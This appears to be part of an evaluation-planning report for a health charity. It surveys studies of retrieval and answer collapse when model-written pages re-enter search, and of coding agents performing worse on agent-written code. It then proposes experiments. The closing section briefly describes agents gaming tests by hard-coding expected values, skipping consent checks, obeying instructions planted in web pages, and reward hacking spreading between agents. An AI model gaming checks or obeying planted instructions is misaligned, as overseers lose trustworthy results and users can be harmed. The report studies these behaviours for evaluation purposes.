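The simulation ran for ten iterations, the first of which used the documents written from memory. Retrieval counted as successful if at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer. The first batch of AI documents usually improved retrieval. With the keyword retriever BM25, the success rate on the TriviaQA questions rose from 62.5% to 82.0%, although with another retriever, BGE, the rate on the NQ questions fell from 77.0% to 73.0%. Between the first and last iterations, success fell by an average of 21.4% on NQ and 19.4% on PopQA (apparently in relative terms). The accuracy of the models' answers stayed about the same.

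Retrieval success can fall while accuracy stays the same because retrieval success counts the questions with at least one correct document in the top five, while accuracy counts correct answers. For example, a model might answer five of ten questions correctly when eight of the ten have a correct document in the top five. As the model's answers accumulate, they fill the top five for every question, so only the five questions it answers correctly still have a correct document there. Retrieval success falls from eight to five, but the number of correct answers is still five. Chen and colleagues found this pattern on all four sets. In the later iterations, fewer than 1% of questions switched between a right and a wrong answer.

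In 2026, a user who got a wrong answer from the charity's assistant might have found a correct page among the sources. After several rounds of the simulation, the sources would match the wrong answer.

By the tenth iteration, human documents made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every set of questions. This is largely because the simulation had five models each add one document per question per iteration, so the index eventually held about 50 AI documents on each question, enough to fill all 50 places. The figure shows what happens when only AI text is added, but it is a poor estimate of how quickly human pages will disappear from a real search engine's results.

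In another run, Chen and colleagues switched to stronger models over the iterations. On NQ, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top 20 results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%, while answer accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%. They attribute the rise to the stronger models. An organisation that regularly upgrades its assistant could see its test scores improve while its sources get worse.

They also started the loop with documents that argued for a chosen wrong answer to each question. Over time, correct answers became slightly more common and the planted answers slightly less common, but the planted documents still had an effect at the end. Two kinds of filter slowed the loss of human text without stopping it. Removing documents that a detector classed as AI-written kept the share of human text in the top five results on NQ above 30%, but reduced accuracy on every set of questions.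 Removing documents that were too similar to the others maintained accuracy but preserved much less human text.

### *RAG Collapse*: newer models and open questions

Druck and Smith's study is the largest of its kind, with 1,019 questions, 1,528 simulations and more than a million calls to language models. The questions are either entity questions, which ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, or editorial questions, which ask for advice or explanation.

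Each simulation begins with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited for the question. In every round, the model reads its current sources and answers the question ten times. The model then expands one or more of those answers into an online article, with the instruction not to change the answer. The three variants differ in what happens to the articles:

- In Replace All, ten new articles replace all the sources after every round, for ten rounds.
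- In Replace One, one new article replaces one original source per round, so no originals remain by round 10. The simulation lasts 20 rounds.
- In Search, one new article per round joins a pool that keeps the original pages. A retriever picks the ten most relevant passages from the pool, for up to 30 rounds.

An entity question counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same entities. An editorial question counts as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judges every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of questions that had collapsed in the first round, before any self-authored article was available, and in the last round.

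| Variant | Model | Entity: first round | Entity: last round | Editorial: first round | Editorial: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 91.7% | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |
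| Search | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 73.9% | 7.8% | 83.3% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in answer collapse. The first-round figures imply that 126 simulations (8% of the total) had already collapsed at the start. More than half of the simulations used GPT-5.2 in the Search variant, so the overall collapse rate mostly reflects that setup.

All three model families collapsed, but Gemini 3 Pro did so least often and spent less time collapsed. On entity questions, its answers were identical in 44% of rounds, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The GPT simulations started from ChatGPT's sources and the other two from Google's, so Gemini and Claude can be compared more directly with each other than with GPT.

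Collapse often started with the first self-authored article. In Replace One, that article made up 10–20% of the sources, and 22.8% of entity questions had collapsed once the model had read it. At the same point in Replace All, where every source was self-authored, 28.7% had collapsed. For editorial questions, the figures were 50.9% in Replace One and 64.9% in Replace All, although many of these questions had already collapsed in the first round.

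As a control, Druck and Smith ran the simulation without adding any articles written by the model, and the answers did not collapse. This rules out repeated questioning as the cause. However, the control added no articles of any kind, so it doesn't show that the collapse happened because the model wrote the articles.

### Self-authorship or quality?

Druck and Smith looked more closely at the round after the first self-authored article appeared. The models cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles. They cited 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% of the human-written ones, so AI authorship in general made little difference to whether a page was cited.

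To test whether the self-authored articles were simply better sources, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, with the biggest advantage, 1.23 points, in answering the question directly. The researchers then kept only the 193 sources with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Of these, the model cited 38.2% of the self-authored ones and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, the estimated effect of self-authorship on the citation rate was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23 to 29).

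Druck and Smith conclude that the model probably prefers its own answers, but they allow that some quality they did not score could explain the gap. Completeness is a strong candidate. A self-authored article answers the exact question and already combines the points the model took from all the other sources. Whoever writes the next answer can therefore cite that one article for nearly every sentence, even if each original page is excellent. Druck and Smith also found that the Search variant collapsed less when the retriever supplied smaller passages, which they take as a sign that complete answers have more influence.

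The best way to separate the two explanations would be to have a different model, or a person, write the article from the same sources. If the tested model cited that article just as often, it would be favoring complete summaries rather than its own work. Druck and Smith list an experiment with another model's articles as future work. If complete summaries are enough to cause collapse, the risk is much wider than the term "self-authored" suggests, because the web contains far more summaries than articles by any one model.

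Graphite's commercial interest is another reason for caution, especially because Smith is the company's founder and chief executive, according to *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite's own version of the paper. However, Druck and Smith have published their raw data, so others can check the counts.

### How an entity disappears by chance

Suppose the charity's assistant draws on ten pages to answer a question about which remedies to avoid, and two of those pages list liquorice. For simplicity, assume each answer copies the list from one page picked at random, so it has a 20% chance of including liquorice. As in Replace All, ten answers become the ten pages of the next round. The chance that none of them includes liquorice is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. If that happens, liquorice can't reappear in later rounds, because no page is left to copy it from.

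Liquorice will probably survive the first round, but if it is then on only one page, its chance of vanishing in the next round is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. Across all possible first rounds, liquorice has a 24% chance of being gone after two rounds. The average number of pages naming it over many runs stays at two, because the copying favours neither outcome. Every run eventually ends with liquorice on all ten pages or on none, so for the average to stay at two, it must take over in 20% of runs and vanish in 80%.

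This accounts for some of what happens in Replace All, but chance alone can't explain how quickly answers collapse in Replace One. Replacing one page can at most reduce the number of pages that name liquorice from two to one, so by chance alone the ten answers would still differ almost every time. Since more than a fifth of entity questions had collapsed by that point, the models must have relied on the new article far more than on the other sources.

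Real models also depart from simple copying in ways that speed up the loss of rare items. An entity mentioned in about five of the ten sources appeared in roughly as many answers as one mentioned in all ten, so common entities soon appeared in every answer. Even among entities that appeared in all ten first-round answers, 7–10% were missing by the end. In one simulation about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at first and in none at the end.

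A simulation can therefore predict that variety will fall without predicting what will survive. Druck and Smith mostly ran each question once, which suits their aim of estimating how often collapse occurs. To find out how often a particular safety warning disappears, the charity would have to run the same question many times. Druck and Smith put the cost at $5 or more per simulation, so running 50 questions 20 times each would cost at least $5,000.

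### Several models sharing one database

A real index contains articles based on many models' answers. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLM Web Dynamics* with three small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models' shared database began with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost equally between positive, neutral and negative. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin. Each model did this 40 times per step, and one of its 40 sentences went into the database.

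After t steps the database holds 3t synthetic posts, so their share is 3t / (20 + 3t), which passes 50% at step 7 and reaches 90% at step 60. To measure how far the models differed, Wang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each model's 40 answers and combined the distances between the three averages into a single number, which fell from about 20 to about 5. At the start, one model wrote about a price near $30,000 and another about companies such as PayPal adopting cryptocurrency. By the end, all three mentioned mainstream adoption, a growing user base, regulation, volatility and security concerns in almost the same words. Each model's own answers had also become more alike.

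If this happens on the web, asking a second model to check the first will be less useful, because both will have learned the same phrases from the same pool. But the experiment covers one question, and part of the convergence may come from its design. The models read about 10 posts at the first step and about 100 at the last. Two random samples of 100 posts resemble each other more than two samples of 10 do, so the models would probably have become more alike even if people had written all the new posts. Wang and colleagues don't report a run that tests this.

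They also sketch a proof that a simplified statistical version of the system converges. For convenience, they assume that the database starts empty, which removes the human posts. They regard convergence as neither good nor bad in itself.

### Choosing a measure of variety

Researchers have used several measures of variety, and each can miss something the charity would care about.

| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
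|---|---|---|
| Identical entities (Druck and Smith) | The names in ten answers | Different advice about the same names |
| Paraphrase judgements (Druck and Smith) | Pairs of answers, as judged by a model | A small difference that matters, such as a dose |
| Self-BLEU (Chen and colleagues) | Three-word sequences that the top five documents share | Documents that make the same point in different words |
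| Embedding distance (Wang and colleagues) | The average meaning of each model's answers | Which facts have disappeared |

The paraphrase measure also has a sampling error. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and Druck and Smith checked ten of them in each round to save money. If one answer differed from the other nine, they would miss it about 8% of the time and record a collapse. That is too rare to change their main result, but an evaluator who cares about a single differing answer should check all 45 pairs.

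A better approach for a health assistant would be to list the warnings that a good answer should contain and count how many of the ten answers include each one. This would separate harmless convergence from harmful convergence, since ten answers that all give the complete set of warnings are better than ten that each leave out a different one.

### Questions with one right answer

Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) points out that people asking who won the 2024 Super Bowl want everyone to get the same answer. Druck and Smith excluded such questions for this reason. Their collapse rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the charity's assistant will become less accurate. Some of the variety that their simulations removed also had little value, such as variety in which ten streamers a model lists.

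*Spiral of Silence* fills part of this gap, since its questions have right answers and its loop left accuracy roughly unchanged. For factual questions, the main risk is that errors become permanent. Many health questions are partly factual and partly open-ended. Whether a remedy interacts with a drug has one right answer, but there are several reasonable ways to describe the risk and several groups of people to warn. An evaluator could score the two parts separately.

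### If people keep publishing

In all three simulations, every new document comes from a model. Druck and Smith acknowledge that people would keep publishing, but say they left this out because it would add many more settings to choose.

The liquorice example can show how much difference new human pages might make. Suppose each new page has a probability h of being written independently by a person, and otherwise copies one of the ten current pages. Let F be the probability that two pages trace back to the same copied page. Two new pages can share an origin only if both are copies, which has a probability of (1 − h)². In that case, either they copied the same page, with a probability of 1/10, or they copied two different pages that already shared an origin. In the long run:

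F = (1 − h)² × (1/10 + 9/10 × F)

If h is zero, F is 1, which means every page descends from a single original. F falls to 0.30 if 10% of new pages are independent, and to 0.03 if half are. In this example, a modest supply of independent pages is enough to prevent complete collapse, and liquorice can return after it has vanished.

The real effect would be smaller if the model relied more on its own articles than on other pages, as it did in Replace One. The human pages must also be independent of the model. Druck and Smith note that a writer may ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article unaided. A detector would correctly classify the text as human, even though the list came from the model.

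An evaluator also can't assume that people will publish as much as they do now. *AI and the Collapse of the www*, a theoretical economics paper, argues that AI answers divert the visits that pay for publishers' work, and that information that is expensive to produce could become unsustainable on the open web even if the answers are accurate. A better simulation would test several levels of supply of human-written pages. Performative prediction theory already allows for this, since *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a version in which one source of data is unaffected by the model.

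### Whether the articles would be retrieved

Replace All and Replace One put articles the model wrote directly into its input, although a real search engine might not return them. In the Search variant, these articles enter the input only if the search retrieves them. With the same model and questions, the collapse rate on entity questions was about 11 points lower in Search than in the other two variants.

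The model's articles still face much less competition in the simulation than they would on the web. If a question starts with ten original pages, the pool holds 29 self-authored articles by round 30, or 74% of the total, and all of them address the exact question. A real index contains millions of other pages. The results also depend on the retriever, since Xion and Nejdl found that a retriever's training determines whether it favours AI text at all. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company is "constantly refining" its indexing and ranking, so the retriever used in 2028 may treat such articles differently.

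Nobody appears to have measured how much of what a model retrieves is self-authored. The AI-written share of ChatGPT's references gives only an upper limit on the share of self-authored pages, because it also includes text from other models and text unrelated to any earlier answer to the same question. Only about 3% of entity questions had collapsed at the start of Druck and Smith's main simulations, even though nearly 40% of the sources were already AI-written. Perhaps few of those pages were self-authored, or perhaps real search results are varied enough to counteract them.

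### From rounds to calendar time

A round has no date attached. To use these simulations in a projected environment for December 2028, the charity has to estimate how many rounds will fit into two years. For Replace One, a rough conversion is:

rounds per year = number of sources × r × a

Here, r is the yearly rate at which new pages replace the sources for a question, and a is the fraction of those new pages that are self-authored. The table shows how many rounds two years would contain for a question with ten sources. The lower value of r is the illustrative turnover rate used earlier for the web as a whole. At the higher value, sources are replaced about twice a year. This may be closer to the actual rate for pages an assistant retrieves, since the pages that AI engines cite can change substantially within ten weeks.

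| Self-authored fraction of new sources | r = 0.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 20% | 1 round | 8 rounds |
| 50% | 2.5 rounds | 20 rounds |

Two years could correspond to anything from a quarter of a round to the entire simulation, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured well. Even 20 rounds' worth of new articles would not reproduce the end of Replace One, because other pages would arrive too. If 20% of new sources are self-authored, about two of the ten sources will be self-authored in the long run. The later rounds therefore represent a web where almost every new page about a question comes from one model's answers. For a two-year projection, the 22.8% collapse rate after one self-authored article is more useful than the 79.6% rate at the end.

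*Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how answers to a new question spread over time between websites, a search engine and an AI assistant. Each process has a rate per unit of time, with separate rates for people posting new answers, the search engine indexing pages, and users asking the assistant. Another parameter sets the fraction of the assistant's answers that ends up on the web.

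Suppose regulators approve a new drug, and users ask an assistant about it 10,000 times a month. If one answer in 1,000 becomes a web page, the assistant contributes ten pages a month. If people independently write five pages a month, the assistant will have written two-thirds of the new pages, a far larger share than for a drug with decades of literature. Garetto and colleagues also examined questions on the Stack Exchange websites and found that good answers to new questions take considerable time and human effort. The loop could therefore begin before there is much reliable material to correct it.

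The charity could estimate these rates separately for old and new drugs, then run the loop only for as many rounds as the estimates support. In each run, it should add new human-written pages at the expected rate. It should also repeat the simulation with articles that a different model wrote from the same sources, which would show whether it needs to worry about its own assistant's answers or about AI summaries in general.

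## Seeding codebases with agent-written code

When a coding agent edits the files in a repository, the next agent to work there opens those same files. On the web, by contrast, a publisher has to post a model's answer and a search engine has to return it before another model reads it.

Suppose the health charity also runs appointment-booking software that people wrote and a coding agent now maintains. By December 2028, agents may have written half of the code. To test an agent under those conditions in advance, an evaluator can make two versions of the repository that do the same things but differ in who wrote the code. The evaluator then gives the same agent the same task in both versions and scores the results with the same tests, which are short programs that check whether other code behaves correctly. In the earlier notation, M stays fixed and only E changes. Software suits this method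 because tests give a score without a human or AI judge.

### CodeThread: one task on two versions of the code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework called CodeThread that makes this comparison. It draws on existing benchmarks in which each task consists of a real bug report or feature request (an issue), the project's code at the time, and tests for a correct solution. The procedure has six steps:

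1. Remove the bodies of selected functions, keeping their names and inputs.
2. Have a language model describe what the missing code should do.
3. Have an agent write new bodies from that description. The original bodies serve as the human version.
4. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails the tests for the original issue.
5. Have an agent resolve the original issue twice, once in each version.
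6. Compare how often the result passes all the tests.

The fourth step makes the two versions equivalent as far as the tests can tell, and ensures that the follow-on task still needs doing.

Patel and colleagues found 1,377 suitable tasks in four benchmarks and tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Their main comparison covers only the 406 tasks they could run with all four models. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code. The bottom row pools the four benchmarks.

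| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug fixes) | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (mixed tasks) | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (new features) | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The results range from a 13.1-point drop to a 6.2-point gain, but the gain is only one extra task out of 16. GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 tasks on each kind of code, so its 12.5-point drop on FeatBench, a difference of two tasks, is weak evidence that agent-written code hurts its performance. Across the four models, the average drop was 5.5 points. It was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1 points.

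Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some of these differences are chance. A better test is the 454 cases, across the full set of runs, in which a model succeeded on one version and failed on the other. Chance alone would split these about evenly, but the model succeeded on the human version in 64.3% of them, which is too uneven to be chance.

The human code may have had advantages other than quality. The projects' developers wrote the tests for the follow-on issue while working with the human version, so the tests may favor code that follows its conventions. The original code is also public, and a model trained on it may be able to extend it more easily.

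### What predicted failure

To find out what made agent code harder to build on, Patel and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 405 of the cases where the outcomes differed. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature raised the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human version.

| Feature | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Agent code handled bad input or errors differently from human code | 1.83 (1.15–2.92) |
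| Follow-on edit was longer when built on agent code | 1.88 (1.02–3.46) |
| Task was easier for the other models | 1.42 (1.12–1.78) |
| Agent code had more possible paths through it | 0.92 (0.53–1.61) |
| Agent code was more deeply nested | 1.00 (0.67–1.48) |
| Agent code had more lines | 0.92 (0.53–1.61) |

The usual measures of messy code, in the last three rows, predicted nothing. The clearest property of the inherited code was how it handled unexpected input. Suppose a function in the booking software looks up a patient's phone number. If the number is missing, the human version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns a blank. Both versions pass every existing test, but a later feature that relies on the error to catch incomplete records will work only with the human version.

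This mechanism explains only some of the losses. A language model judged whether the failing test could be traced to a difference in the agent's code and found a link in 54 of 262 cases, about a fifth. Patel and colleagues have not identified the cause of most of the others.

### Mistakes that carry over

A newer paper, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points to a simpler cause. Its experiment used 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Tests with five coding systems and two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

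Agents' success rate on the new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), a gap similar to CodeThread's average. The gap grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier changes, the rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

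Most of the damage came from code that was already broken. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own version failed at least one earlier test before the new task began, and agents almost never fixed these failures. In the remaining pairs, where the agent's version passed all the earlier tests, the gap on the new task was 1.4 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads text as though it were an open file. Its version dropped the line endings and failed the tests. On the next task, the agent read its own faulty code, reused the same approach and failed again. When it worked from the developers' code instead, it solved the second task.

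These results seem to conflict with CodeThread, which found a gap even though it admitted only agent code that passed the existing tests. One possible reason is that CodeThread's agents rewrote whole functions, while the changes in the newer study were small (the developers' versions had a median of 17 lines). The newer study also used newer models. In addition, an agent whose earlier changes all passed was probably working on an easier sequence, where inherited code matters less. Running both designs with the same models would help explain the difference.

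The agents in the newer study could not see the tests they were breaking. If the charity runs its full test suite after every change and rejects changes that fail, it should expect a smaller loss than 5.6 points, though tests never cover everything.

### Cleaner code and the same pass rate

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied the cleanliness of code rather than its authorship. They defined cleanliness by the number of rule violations, such as duplicated logic and overlong functions, found by the code scanner SonarQube. Both work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, so the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

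They built six minimal pairs, each with two versions of a repository that behave alike but differ in cleanliness. An agent degraded a clean repository for three pairs and cleaned up a messy one for the other three. They reran the tests throughout to check that behaviour had not changed. They then wrote 33 tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt each one ten times per version, for 660 trials.

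The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on cleaner code and 92.1% on messier code. On cleaner code, however, it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process), wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

| Tasks | Number | Pass rate | Tokens read | File revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
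| In one complex region | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Controls, where the versions barely differ | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

The control tasks give a sense of the noise. Token use on them differed by 3.8% when it should not have differed at all, and their 75% fall in revisits came from three rereads on a single task. Among the other tasks, cleaner code reduced token use on 16 and increased it on 11. The saving of 7 to 8% is therefore plausible but uncertain. The fall in revisits is better supported because it appeared in all six repositories. The unchanged pass rate is more credible because it is the less convenient result for a company that sells code-quality tools.

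### Why both results can hold

CodeThread found that authorship affects an agent's success, while the minimal-pair study found that cleanliness does not. These findings are compatible because cleanliness and authorship are different variables. The agent-rewritten version was messier in three of the six minimal pairs and cleaner in the other three, so the study did not isolate the effect of agent authorship. It also held behaviour constant as far as the tests could check, whereas the best predictor of failure in CodeThread was a change in behaviour that the tests had missed. Both studies found that complexity has little effect on whether the agent succeeds.

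The minimal-pair study could also have missed a modest effect. Over 90% of tests passed on both sides, which left little room for cleaner code to help. In CodeThread, by contrast, success rates on the human code ranged from 39% to 75%. The difference in pass rate between the two sides also varied across repositories, from −6.5 to +5.0 points, which is enough to hide a loss of a few points.

Surrounding code can matter far more when it contains a pattern that the agent copies. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere contained a safety check and one where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code without the known vulnerability 91% of the time when the check was present and 42% of the time when it was missing.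 The average drop across the five agents was 35.4 percentage points.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. When asked to explain their choices, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project about 77% of the time. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap.

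In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones that the task did not depend on. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the rate of correct and secure new applications by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. AI models had written the existing applications in both conditions, so the difference came from what the code contained. If agents wrote half of the charity's repository, their code could make later work safer or more dangerous, depending on how secure it was.

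### How agent code changes over repeated edits

A single rewrite may not resemble code that agents have worked on for two years. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a small program from a description, then extends its own code through three to eight stages without seeing the tests. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 stages. The study covered 15 models, none of which passed every test for a whole problem.

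The study tracked two measures of quality. Verbosity is the fraction of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the fraction of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To compute it, the researchers give each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one large function with 12 paths and 100 lines, for a mass of 120, and ten small functions with a combined mass of 120. Its erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature inside the large function, bringing it to 20 paths and 144 lines, its mass doubles to 240 and the program's erosion rises to 67%. If the agent had added the same mass in new small functions instead, erosion would have fallen to 33%.

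Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories.

| Measure | Agent programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 (median) |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 (median) |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agent and human steps differ because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while the human figures come from up to 30 sampled commits (saved changes) in projects that may be large and mature. Comparing the averages is fairer than comparing the rates, but it still compares small, unreviewed programs with software that people use.

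A prompt listing habits to avoid also cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The prompt lowered the starting level of these problems more reliably than it slowed the decline in code quality. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed every test at 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%.

The main lesson for an evaluator seeding a repository is to let the seeded code go through several rounds of editing, because one clean rewrite would miss the build-up. But the raw output of repeated agent editing would overstate the erosion found in real repositories. Replacing half of an average human repository, by mass, with average agent code from this benchmark would raise erosion from 0.34 to about 0.51. The typical rise was 0.014 in 321 real repositories with enough history before and after January 2024. Agents have probably written much less than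 half of the code in those repositories, but review and selection by maintainers must also account for some of the difference.

### What agent code looks like in real projects

Field data can help set the remaining choices, starting with which agent writes the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reversed 6.1% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people, and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The data end in mid-2025, and people may give different agents different work, but a repository seeded by one agent poorly represents agent code in general.

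Scattering agent-written functions at random through a codebase would produce an unrealistic mixture. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found signs that agents mostly work on code that agents wrote, in different parts of a project from those people work on. It also found that agent code received a somewhat higher share of bug fixes than human code.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that when a person fixed a bug, the previous commit to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict. This seems to be evidence against the idea that agents introduce more bugs than people. But agents may tend to work in separate files from people and fix their own mistakes, in which case human bug fixes would rarely follow an agent's commit even if agent code were no better than human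 code.

### An experiment that varies the share

None of these studies varies the agent-written share of a whole repository. CodeThread changes a few functions and leaves the rest human-written, the minimal pairs differ in cleanliness, and Pan and colleagues say they did not study mixed histories. Two experiments come closer by varying the amount of a pattern, though not the amount of agent-written code. Sun and colleagues raised the number of neighbouring applications from one to five and found stronger effects in both directions. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) varied how many of three related files used a particular coding pattern and recorded how often agents adopted it.

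The design below combines the strongest parts of the existing studies. A direct test could use versions of each repository in which agents wrote 0%, 25%, 50% and 90% of the lines inside functions, excluding test code.

1. Choose 20 private repositories that people wrote before 2022 and that have thorough tests. Private code is less likely to be in a model's training data, and the early date makes the 0% version truly human.
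2. Have agents rewrite functions by CodeThread's method, module by module, until they have written 25% of the lines. Save a copy, then continue to 50% and 90%. Each version then contains all the agent code in the one before it.
3. Accept a rewritten module only if all the existing tests pass.
4. Write ten follow-on tasks per repository that describe only what a user would see. As in the minimal-pair study, check that a reference solution passes the new tests on every version and that the untouched code fails them.
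5. Set five of the tasks in code that agents rewrite first, and five in the last 10%, which stays human in every version.
6. Have an agent attempt every task ten times on every version.

All comparisons take place within one repository because projects differ so much. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve.

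The fifth step separates two possible effects. If only the code being edited matters, success on the first five tasks will fall as the share of agent-written code rises from 0% to 25% and then level off, while success on the other five will not change. If the surrounding code also matters, success on both groups will keep falling as the share rises.

Under the first possibility, CodeThread's average gives a rough forecast for ordinary tasks. In the 25% version, a task that changes a single function has a 25% chance of changing an agent-written one, so the expected drop is 0.25 × 5.5, or about 1.4 points. The expected drop is 2.7 points at 50% and 4.9 at 90%. Performance would fall sooner on tasks that touch several functions. If agent code were scattered at random, a task involving three functions would include at least one agent-written function 58% of the time in the 25% version and 88%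 of the time in the 50% version. Keeping agent code together in modules brings the curve of expected drop against the share of agent code closer to a straight line.

Effects this small require many runs. With n pairs of runs, of which a fraction d have different outcomes, the smallest difference that an experiment will detect four times out of five is roughly:

2.8 × √(d / n)

In CodeThread, d was about 0.18. Each group of five tasks gives 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 pairs for each comparison with the 0% version, so the smallest detectable difference is about 3.8 points. This is enough to detect a 5.5-point loss from editing agent code, but detecting a smaller effect from the surrounding code would require more tasks. The calculation is optimistic because ten attempts at one task provide less information than ten different tasks would. The four versions require 8,000 runs per agent, which would cost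 at most $24,000 at CodeThread's limit of $3 a run.

A few extra versions at 50% would help to explain whatever the main experiment finds:

| Extra version at 50% | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A different agent writes the code | Whether the effect depends on the author |
| Agent code scattered across all modules | Whether clustering matters |
| Several rounds of feature changes before the test | Whether erosion adds to the loss |
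| Rewrites checked for identical error handling | Whether CodeThread's main suspect is responsible |
| Developers rewrite the same functions, in two repositories | Whether any rewrite causes the loss, whoever writes it |

The evaluator should record the pass rate, whether earlier tests still pass, how many tokens the agent uses, and the agent's exposure, defined here as the fraction of the lines it opens that are agent-written.

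To place its own software on the resulting curve, the charity would need to know its current share of agent-written code. Commit labels are a poor guide to that share. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes one company's repository in which 29% of commits name an AI co-author, but only two of the five developers use the label. The project also began with a single import of about 241,000 lines that an AI coding agent had first built, and the codebase now has about 406,000 lines.

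The turnover model from earlier gives a rough projection for the booking software. Suppose agents have written 10% of the code today, they write 75% of new code (the figure *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes for Google), and a quarter of the code turns over each year. After two years the agent-written share would be 0.75 − 0.65 × 0.607, or about 36%, so the charity would look between the 25% and 50% versions. The 90% version would suit a project that agents had built almost from the start.

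## Measuring changes in conduct as well as accuracy

If a coding agent adds a feature to the charity's booking software and every test passes, it may have solved the problem properly, or it may have copied an earlier agent's trick of returning exactly the values the tests check for. Both count as successes in the pass rate. Measuring accuracy alone would also miss an agent that skips a patient-consent check because an earlier agent skipped one and nobody objected, or a health assistant that gives the right dose while obeying an instruction somebody planted in a web page.

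These are differences in conduct, meaning how a model reaches its result and whether it follows its instructions. Measuring conduct usually requires a second check. In the experiments on copied vulnerabilities, Sun and colleagues confirmed that the agent's code built successfully and then ran a known attack on it. Without the attack, an unsafe program would have counted as a success.

### What agents do after seeing an accepted cheat

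*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that other agents' work can change a model's conduct. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six commercial models, and registered each design and analysis in advance.

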